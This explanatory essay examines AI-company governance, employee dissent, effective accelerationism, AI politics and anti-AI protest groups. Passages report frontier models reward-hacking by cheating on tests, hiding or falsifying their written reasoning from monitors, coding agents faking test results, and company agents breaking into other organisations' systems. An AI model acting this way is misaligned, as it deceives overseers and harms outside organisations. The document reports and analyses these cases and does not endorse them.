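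In Weber's terms, charismatic authority, which rests on followers' belief in a leader, seems to have prevailed over the board's formal authority. The directors had every legal power they needed, but they could not run a company whose staff would not work for them.

Financial interest could also explain why employees signed the letter. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Someone with no particular admiration for him could have signed to protect several years' savings. Employees also risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The board, meanwhile, had given them almost no specific reasons for its decision.

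The number of signatures cannot settle the matter, because once most colleagues have signed a letter, anyone who refuses becomes conspicuous. The 700 signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than 700 independent judgements would be. It would help to know whether recent recruits with few shares to sell signed as readily as long-serving staff, but nobody has published those figures.

People also disagree about what the directors were trying to stop. Hao attributes the dismissal to an ideological rift over whether private capital would corrupt OpenAI's purpose. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or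 the pace of development. Even if the firm is right, the board could not enforce its decision, which matters for any future board that does act on safety grounds.

Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, so they are much harder to remove than Altman was. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's mission and can override decisions on safety, for example by delaying a release. In *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, Tangermann (2026) relays doubts from The Verge's interviews, including one with a former employee who did not believe the trust had "any meaningful power". Ann Lipton, a law professor, said that outsiders must decide whether to trust the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance society's interests. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, critics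 told McQue (2026) that outside shareholders will now test the company's commitment to safety.

### What leaving costs

Unvested shares are an example of what Kanter called investment, because employees who leave lose them. Suppose an employee receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If the share price stays the same, leaving after one year costs $3 million and leaving after three costs $1 million. If the price has tripled by the end of the third year, the remaining shares are also worth $3 million, so experienced staff at a fast-growing company can be as reluctant to leave as new staff.

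Until 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and forbade them to mention the agreement. Those who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested, as the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in May of that year. For example, someone who left after three years with $3 million of vested shares and $1 million unvested would lose the unvested shares and, by refusing to sign, put the vested ones at risk too. The penalty for speaking therefore grew with length of service, so the people who knew most about the company had the most to lose.

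Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. In response to Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and carried Altman's signature. OpenAI removed the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and one of its founders said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones.

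OpenAI's threat to take former employees' shares could deter them from speaking even though the company never carried it out, because they could not know that it wouldn't. Anyone who kept quiet as a precaution left no record of what they would have said, so the public criticism of OpenAI before May 2024 is a poor guide to how much its former staff disapproved of the company.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

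Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a series of posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

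He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the shares makes it less likely that his warning was a marketing stunt. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but they give him little obvious reason to invent the warning, since he criticised both companies and his posts encouraged calls for regulation.

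Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make it skip steps in overseeing its models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which colleagues could use to justify pushing ahead. Fear of a less scrupulous rival can hold a group together and also give it a reason to do what it would otherwise consider reckless.

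His first post received about 170 million views. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before with less effect. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action, while Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the episode a "psy-op", as Duncan recounts.

Anthropic's staff agreed with Coxon to a surprising extent. Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan that involved continuing to build AI. *I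 Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes that the dispute was never about the facts.

Groups that isolate their members usually attack people who leave and warn others. Anthropic's leaders agreed with Coxon's warning, which counts against calling the company an echo chamber. But their agreement also made it easier to accept the warning without acting on it. Senior people at the company openly discuss human extinction, so saying that the work is dangerous is hardly dissent there. Coxon disagreed with them about whether to continue the work, and he had no visible effect on that. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he joined protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters, where an earlier campaigner had gone on hunger strike.

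### Whether doubts reach the top

Five days after the listing, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article about internal debates at both companies. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

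Their reasons were partly technical. Both companies rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write out before acting, but sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or produced a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

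Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins with training. It said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

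The employees' worries have clearly reached the executives in some form, because executives have expressed similar ones in public. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Amodei has written that development is becoming too fast to keep safe. It is less clear how much the worries affect decisions. The delay and the new requirements are evidence of some effect, but both companies described these measures themselves, and neither gave enough detail for an outsider to judge how much it gave up.

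Mills's report also cannot show how common the doubts are. It draws on two dozen sources, some of them outsiders, while the two companies employ thousands. Alarmed people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, but employees with millions of dollars in unsold shares have a reason to say nothing. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run independently of the companies, would be much better evidence. The outside evaluators whom both companies have begun to place among their staff might be able to conduct one.

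If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models to themselves, they may reduce misuse, but outsiders will find it harder to check what staff say about those models. The public would then have to rely even more on people who share an employer, a mission and a financial interest.

### Safety research that becomes a product

Several of OpenAI's most profitable ideas began as safety projects. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, lists scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as it grows, along with code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers wanted to use the last of these to teach systems human intentions. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. The method also made language models pleasant and useful enough to sell, and some of the safety researchers felt that the company had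 turned their work against its purpose.

A company has good commercial reasons to study some dangers more than others. If a chatbot insults customers or helps a user make a weapon, the company may lose business or face a lawsuit, so research that prevents this pays for itself. A company gains much less this year from finding out whether its methods would still work on a model far more intelligent than its makers, or how thousands of agents from competing companies would behave together. Research on these questions can therefore end up with fewer staff and less computing power, even if nobody forbids it.

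When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but he said the team had struggled to get enough. Altman and OpenAI's president answered that the company had raised awareness of the risks and would keep investing in safety.

Commercial pressure can support long-term safety. A customer who pays for a reliable coding agent will complain if it fakes its test results, so companies now have a business reason to work on reward hacking, which safety researchers had worried about for years before such agents existed. Staff can also study the newest models, which researchers elsewhere often cannot do. The worry is about problems that harm no customer until it is too late to fix them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative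 to OpenAI* that Amodei has admitted his company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

### The case for working inside

For years, forums for effective altruists and AI safety researchers encouraged readers to take jobs at the leading AI companies. The argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, so careful people should be among the builders, where they can study the strongest models, influence release decisions, and develop methods that competitors may copy. A successful company also carries more weight with governments than a campaign group.

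The argument can be written as a comparison of risks. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if an ordinary company builds the decisive system, *c* the lower chance if a careful company builds it, and *s* the chance that the careful company gets there first. By competing, the careful company also speeds up the race, which adds a risk *a*. Its existence reduces the total risk only if

*a* < *s* × (*r* − *c*).

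If *r* is 20 per cent, *c* is 10 per cent and *s* is 0.3, the company does good as long as its effect on the race adds less than 3 percentage points of risk. If competitors copy its safety methods and this lowers their risk by 2 points, the limit rises to 4.4 points. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Insiders tend to think their company is much more careful than its rivals, which would make *c* low, and that the race is unstoppable, which would make *a* small. Critics such as Hao believe that safety-minded people sped up the technology they hoped to slow, which would make *a* large. An individual researcher also has to ask who would take the job otherwise, and whether that person would be less careful.

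Critics call the reasoning self-serving because it supports what its proponents would probably like to do anyway. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accuses the company of making pious claims about preventing an apocalypse while its own pace brings one closer. 虎嗅网 reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about $280 million of shares at the listing. Nolan describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and parts of the safety movement that helped create it.

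The founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, though they can revoke the pledge, and many early employees joined before anyone could have known what the shares would be worth. Their financial interest is still a reason to want the argument checked by people who gain nothing from it, though it does not make the argument wrong. The estimate of *c* is especially hard to trust, because the people best placed to judge how careful a company is are mostly people it pays.

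The argument can also justify continuing in almost any circumstances. If a new model is more dangerous than expected, that becomes another reason for careful people to build it first. A company can guard against this by stating in advance what would make it stop. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. It later dropped the firm commitment, as 虎嗅网's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) recounts. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, argued that stopping training would not help, and Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, acknowledged that he had pushed for the change. They may be right that a company that stops alone only lets less careful competitors take the lead. But employees and outsiders could hold Anthropic to the earlier promise, while the newer statement that it "may slow down or hold back" leaves much more to its leaders'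 judgement.

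## Effective accelerationism, from online joke to political influence

Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic who fear AI defend building it by arguing that somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. Accelerationists don't think this work needs such a defence. They expect AI to bring cures, wealth and eventually the settlement of space, and they think the people who want to slow it down are the real danger.

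### From a joke to a manifesto

In May 2022 the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that parodied effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos called the idea a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several readers asked in reply what it was. The founders borrowed "accelerationism" from the British philosopher Nick Land, who had described capitalism as a kind of intelligence that keeps speeding up.

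Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. Its reporters matched details Jezos had let slip with public facts about Verdon, and a forensics expert compared recordings of the two voices. Verdon had by then co-founded Extropic, a start-up that raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of AI chip, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) recounts.

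The movement already had a rich admirer in Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) consists mostly of short statements that begin "We believe". It ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", whose work Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. Beff Jezos comes first only because the list is alphabetical and the account's name starts with an @ sign. The list also includes Adam Smith, the anti-nuclear campaigner Bertrand Russell, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

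Andreessen also lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. They include stagnation, bureaucracy, central planning and the precautionary principle. He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, whose names he says include "existential risk" and "tech ethics". His list thus combines the concerns of AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who seldom cite each other. Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) compares the manifesto with an older creed that also promised mastery over nature but glorified the state rather than markets.

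### The argument from physics

Verdon and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, set out the theory in July 2022. In outline, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) argues as follows:

1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and releases it as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
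2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy.
3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all forms of this process, since each finds energy and uses it to grow.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help civilisation expand, eventually in non-biological form.

The second step claims more than the physics supports. It relies on a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which in a simple form is

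P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*),

where Δ*S* is the entropy a process produces and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If a process produces entropy of 10*k*, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. This helps explain why eggs do not unscramble. But the formula compares a process with its own reversal, while the second step compares one future with another. A book would produce far more entropy by burning than by sitting on a shelf, and nobody could unburn it, yet books last for centuries because nothing sets them alight.

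The step from physics to ethics is weaker still. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the biology, but that is no reason to let her die. Some supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless. If that were true, no movement would be needed, and governments that regulate AI would be following the universe's will as much as anyone else.

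The standard also conflicts with what most people value. Judged by energy use, a galaxy of unconscious machines would be better than human civilisation. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses this worry by claiming that conscious intelligence would outcompete the "zombie" kind, but gives no evidence.

The same text also argues for variety and against central control, and this argument is stronger. It cites Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology. Roughly stated, selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy's output comes from firms growing at 10 per cent a year and half from firms growing at 2 per cent. The average is 6 per cent and the variance is 0.04², or 0.0016, so average growth at first rises by 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster firms gain ground. If every firm grew at 6 per cent, the variance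 would be zero and selection would not raise the average.

This is a decent reason to let people try different things, and it doesn't depend on any cosmic purpose. But it assumes that a failed experiment harms only the people who tried it. If one firm's failure could destroy all the others, more variety might end the process instead of improving it. The two sides disagree about whether advanced AI could cause that kind of failure.

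### Better arguments for speed

Someone can reject effective accelerationism's thermodynamic argument and still want AI sooner. The most serious reason is that delay could let people die whom AI would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means six million more deaths, and Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder".

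The same arithmetic can favour delay. Eight billion people are alive, so a year's pause that cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average. On these made-up figures, a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.075 points. That is a small reduction to anyone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects safety researchers to use the time well. An accelerationist can answer that a pause would not lower the risk at all, because less scrupulous developers would carry on, though neither side has measured the effect.

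A second argument is against concentrated power. Verdon wants artificial general intelligence to stay beyond the control of any single company or government. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm a16z in June 2023, Andreessen compares AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He expects people who sincerely worry about AI to win rules that mainly protect large companies from competitors. People in AI safety have reason to take this seriously, since strict licensing could leave the most powerful systems with two or three firms. But training the strongest models costs so much that an unregulated market may have the same result.

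Andreessen also points to past scares over technologies such as electric lighting, cars and radio. Nuclear power is probably his best example, because countries that turned away from it burned more coal, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. He concedes that a panic does not rule out a real danger. Warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were right, and manufacturers dismissed them for decades. The record of past scares is an even poorer guide to extinction, because people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived.

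His claim that AI cannot turn on people because it is no more alive than a toaster looks weaker now, because OpenAI's agents, which are not alive either, attacked Hugging Face this year.

### What holds the movement together

In Stark and Bainbridge's classification, e/acc comes closest to an audience cult. People join by adding "e/acc" to their name online and leave by deleting it. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter looks for reasons not to use the label and finds none, and joining required nothing more. Few of Kanter's commitment mechanisms are present. Nobody has to hand over savings, confess to colleagues or give up old friends. The nearest thing to transcendence is the founders' call for "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

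A group that asks so little of people must hold their interest in other ways, such as by giving them an identity. Studio Dirt quotes a joke that the labels technology workers adopt online are "pronouns for tech people". The e/acc label lets engineers who are tired of hearing that their industry does harm take pride in their work. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who interviewed Verdon, presents e/acc as an antidote to dystopian science fiction.

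The movement has also opposed effective altruism and AI safety from the start. In March 2023, Verdon said the founders had met in Twitter's live audio rooms to talk about the meaning of life. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that "we started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "we bonded over that". Members still call their opponents "decels" and "safetycels", and this kind of loyalty is easy to maintain as long as the group has somebody to mock.

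The third tie is financial interest, at least among the movement's leading figures. Verdon's company designs AI hardware, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups whose value strict rules could reduce. Andreessen has compared people who stand to profit from AI regulation to Prohibition's bootleggers, but the same charge of self-interest could apply to him. Financial interest cannot explain why people without such investments adopt the label, and nobody has surveyed them to find out why they do.

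Members of the movement spend much of their time reading and answering opponents, so it is hardly a bubble, but it does have some features of an echo chamber. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that professional AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". That gives readers a reason to discount a whole profession in advance, although in the same essay he wrote that the profession's arguments deserve an answer and tried to give one. In his manifesto, he attributes opponents' views to resentment and offers to help them out of a "labyrinth of pain". After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen's behavior is weak evidence of how the movement's thousands of anonymous accounts behave.

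### Forks and defensive acceleration

Splitting from e/acc is as easy as joining it, because a dissenter only has to change a letter in the name. By September 2023, users were joking about the number of variants. Wallis's theory of schism would predict this, since no one person controls who may speak for technological progress.

Some of the movement's divisions are serious. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence must eventually leave biology behind to reach the stars. Andreessen writes that machines work for people and that the whole process may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Andreessen would presumably object if machines replaced humanity, but it is less clear that Verdon would.

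Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the best-developed alternative in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, with the *d* standing mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". Buterin agrees with Verdon that technology has done enormous good and that concentrated power is dangerous, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He wants to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims. In a follow-up in January 2025, he favoured legal liability for harm from AI and suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency.

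The difficulty with d/acc is telling defence from attack. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and a defender who is slow to install fixes may be worse off. Still, Buterin's proposal shows that someone can be both enthusiastic about technology and frightened of AI. Political campaigners find it harder to take such a position. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, Fortune, 2025) reports that a list of donors to work on AI risk, which government officials have used against the safety movement, includes Buterin, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

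### A super PAC and a seat near the president

In August 2025, investors and an OpenAI executive launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It started with about $100 million and supports a single set of light national regulations that would override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

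A single national rulebook for AI is hard to reconcile with e/acc's theory that variety helps a society find out what works. That theory implies that fifty states trying different AI laws ought to be welcome. A supporter could say that one light rule leaves companies freer to experiment, but it would also stop states from trying different laws.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores of New York, who had written a state AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First spent considerably more to support him. He lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) adds that,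 according to the same analysis, Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

The network spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race, but that candidate also lost in November. Stan reports that most Republicans either network backed in close races lost, and that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

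Access to the president has achieved more than advertising. David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, was Donald Trump's AI adviser for a year and now co-chairs the president's science council, on which Andreessen also sits. In May 2026 the White House, alarmed by the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, considered reviewing the strongest models for 90 days before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that such a long review could let China catch up. A White House spokesperson replied that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

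It is hard to say how much of this is due to effective accelerationism. Sacks mainly cites competition with China, and investors lobbied against regulation long before the movement began. It may have given little more than slogans and confidence to people who already wanted the same policies.

### "Cult" as a political weapon

Andreessen's 2023 essay claimed that "AI risk" had become a cult and mentioned it alongside the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family. As evidence, he took a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and inserted AI terms in brackets. The definition can be adapted equally well to accelerationists, who also expect such a transformation, which the *Notes* call the "technocapital singularity".

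Officials took up the theme in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Trump called fear of AI a hoax, and the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", although Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving.

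People who use labels like these don't have to discuss whether the models are dangerous, and their supporters learn in advance which experts to distrust. Official hostility may also feed the spiral of withdrawal and suspicion that Harvey describes at Jonestown and Waco.

Sacks says donors spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, and cites a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The donors did spend heavily, but much of the money paid for technical research. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Eva Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If the donors had caused the public's distrust, the public would probably share their fear of extinction. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November,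 an outcome safety donors had no obvious reason to want.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the harshest recent case against AI safety in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges asserts that everyone in AI safety outside a core around Yudkowsky is in effect a "smokescreen" for that core. The essay opens with good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. He introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence. To support the title's charge, Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee who uses the same phrase but also calls Yudkowsky a good man and one of the century's most powerful philosophers.

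Influencing people does not mean controlling them. Altman, for example, read Yudkowsky and then built the technology Yudkowsky wants to stop. The smokescreen claim is also impossible to disprove, because those who make it can count any researcher with no tie to Berkeley as further cover. Some groups in this social world, including Leverage and Black Lotus, did real harm, but the evidence on them concerns dozens of people. Safety research now employs far more, many of whom have never lived in a group house or attended a workshop.

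Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, answers the Pentagon in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). He points out that donors guided by GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. He adds that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do as people wished, and that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have since broken into other organisations' systems. The second point is the stronger reply, because a warning that came partly true is evidence about the group's judgement on AI, the subject in dispute. Buying mosquito nets is admirable, but a group can do that and still be insular about AI.

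Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of law and religion writing for Canopy Forum, makes a more careful form of the accusation without using the word "cult". He applies a test from a 1979 American court case, which asks whether a belief system deals with ultimate questions, gives comprehensive answers and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. He concludes that effective altruism and rationalism largely qualify, though he finds the third part hardest to satisfy. May wants policymakers to listen to believers as they would to Quakers on war, respectfully but without mistaking them for neutral experts. Accelerationism would meet the first two parts of the test about as well. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) applies the word "cult" to the belief that superintelligence is near and that building it quickly is a moral duty.

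### What gets funded, regulated or mocked

The weakened review plan is the clearest case in which accelerationists may have changed priorities. Three extra months of testing might have revealed dangerous abilities before release, or might have revealed nothing and delayed something useful. No one will learn which would have happened, because the government did not adopt that policy.

Their effect on funding is harder to see. Venture capitalists put money into AI because they expect a return, and they would probably do so without a manifesto. Ridicule may matter more. Basu reports that people inside AI companies fear warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. An engineer with that fear may keep quiet about a real fault, and a Republican legislator may avoid a bill that would otherwise seem sensible. Both would be responding to the reputation of the people who raised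 the problem, and neither decision would leave a record.

The evidence on the two camps is also very uneven. Rationalists and effective altruists survey themselves, publish long accounts of their failures and argue about them in the comments for years. Accelerationists have produced nothing comparable, and most of what anyone knows about them comes from tweets, podcasts and two or three founding texts. The safety community looks more troubled partly because its members have written so much about their own problems.

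## Protest groups and the split over tactics

People who fear AI have mostly worked behind the scenes, in AI companies, think tanks and government offices. A report by the protest research group Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, called most of this advocacy "insider-focused" and disconnected from the wider public. Since 2023 some campaigners have held street protests instead. They soon disagreed about whether a threat to everyone alive justified breaking the law.

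### From PauseAI to Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group took its name from a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI's local groups hold small demonstrations outside AI companies' offices and talk to legislators, and its rules forbid illegal action. Members dislike the label "anti-AI", and the group says most of them consider themselves techno-optimists.

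Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI but wanted civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. Another group, ControlAI, avoids demonstrations and has persuaded British members of parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

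On 22 February 2025 Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and they refused. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, and she began a seven-day sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. But Reichstadter had entered the county jail the previous December, accused of defying an order to stay away from OpenAI, so Kaufmyn was more likely the first to serve a sentence.

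Stop AI also criticised the community it came from. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that a protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. The group criticised Yudkowsky too, although he wants AI development stopped. Émile Torres, one of its best-known supporters, co-wrote the TESCREAL critique and has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". PauseAI and Stop AI therefore agreed about the danger, but they did not share a loyalty to the older safety community.

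### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

A public statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* says that in November 2025 Kirchner assaulted another member of Stop AI who had refused him access to the group's money. It also says that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. Goldman identifies the victim as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Stop AI said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner then disappeared from his apartment, and on 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside.

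Later reporting has confirmed little beyond this. Goldman writes that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". City Journal describes a 911 call about a man making threats near one of the offices, but says it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the assault comes from Stop AI, which had an interest in distancing itself from him, though it also damaged its own reputation by publishing the story. These accounts don't include Kirchner's version.

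Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence. PauseAI US said it had never worked with Stop AI. But Transformer notes that PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, the year he co-founded Stop AI, so the two groups may have been less separate at first than the statement suggests.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who allegedly also tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses and told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

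Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) lists state charges including attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. The man also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. The district attorney called the incident a "targeted attack", according to the Associated Press (2026). His public defender called it "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. At a hearing in July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of ordinary prosecution. The defence was not seeking diversion for the time being, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at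 OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says he introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and say he was never a member.

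These are the groups' own accounts, and both groups had reason to play down the connection. Even so, 34 messages in two years is little more than one a month, and Elmore says he never went further toward becoming a volunteer. The messages show that he shared the groups' fear of AI, but not that anyone encouraged him to attack. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, his beliefs may explain why he chose that target better than they explain why he became violent.

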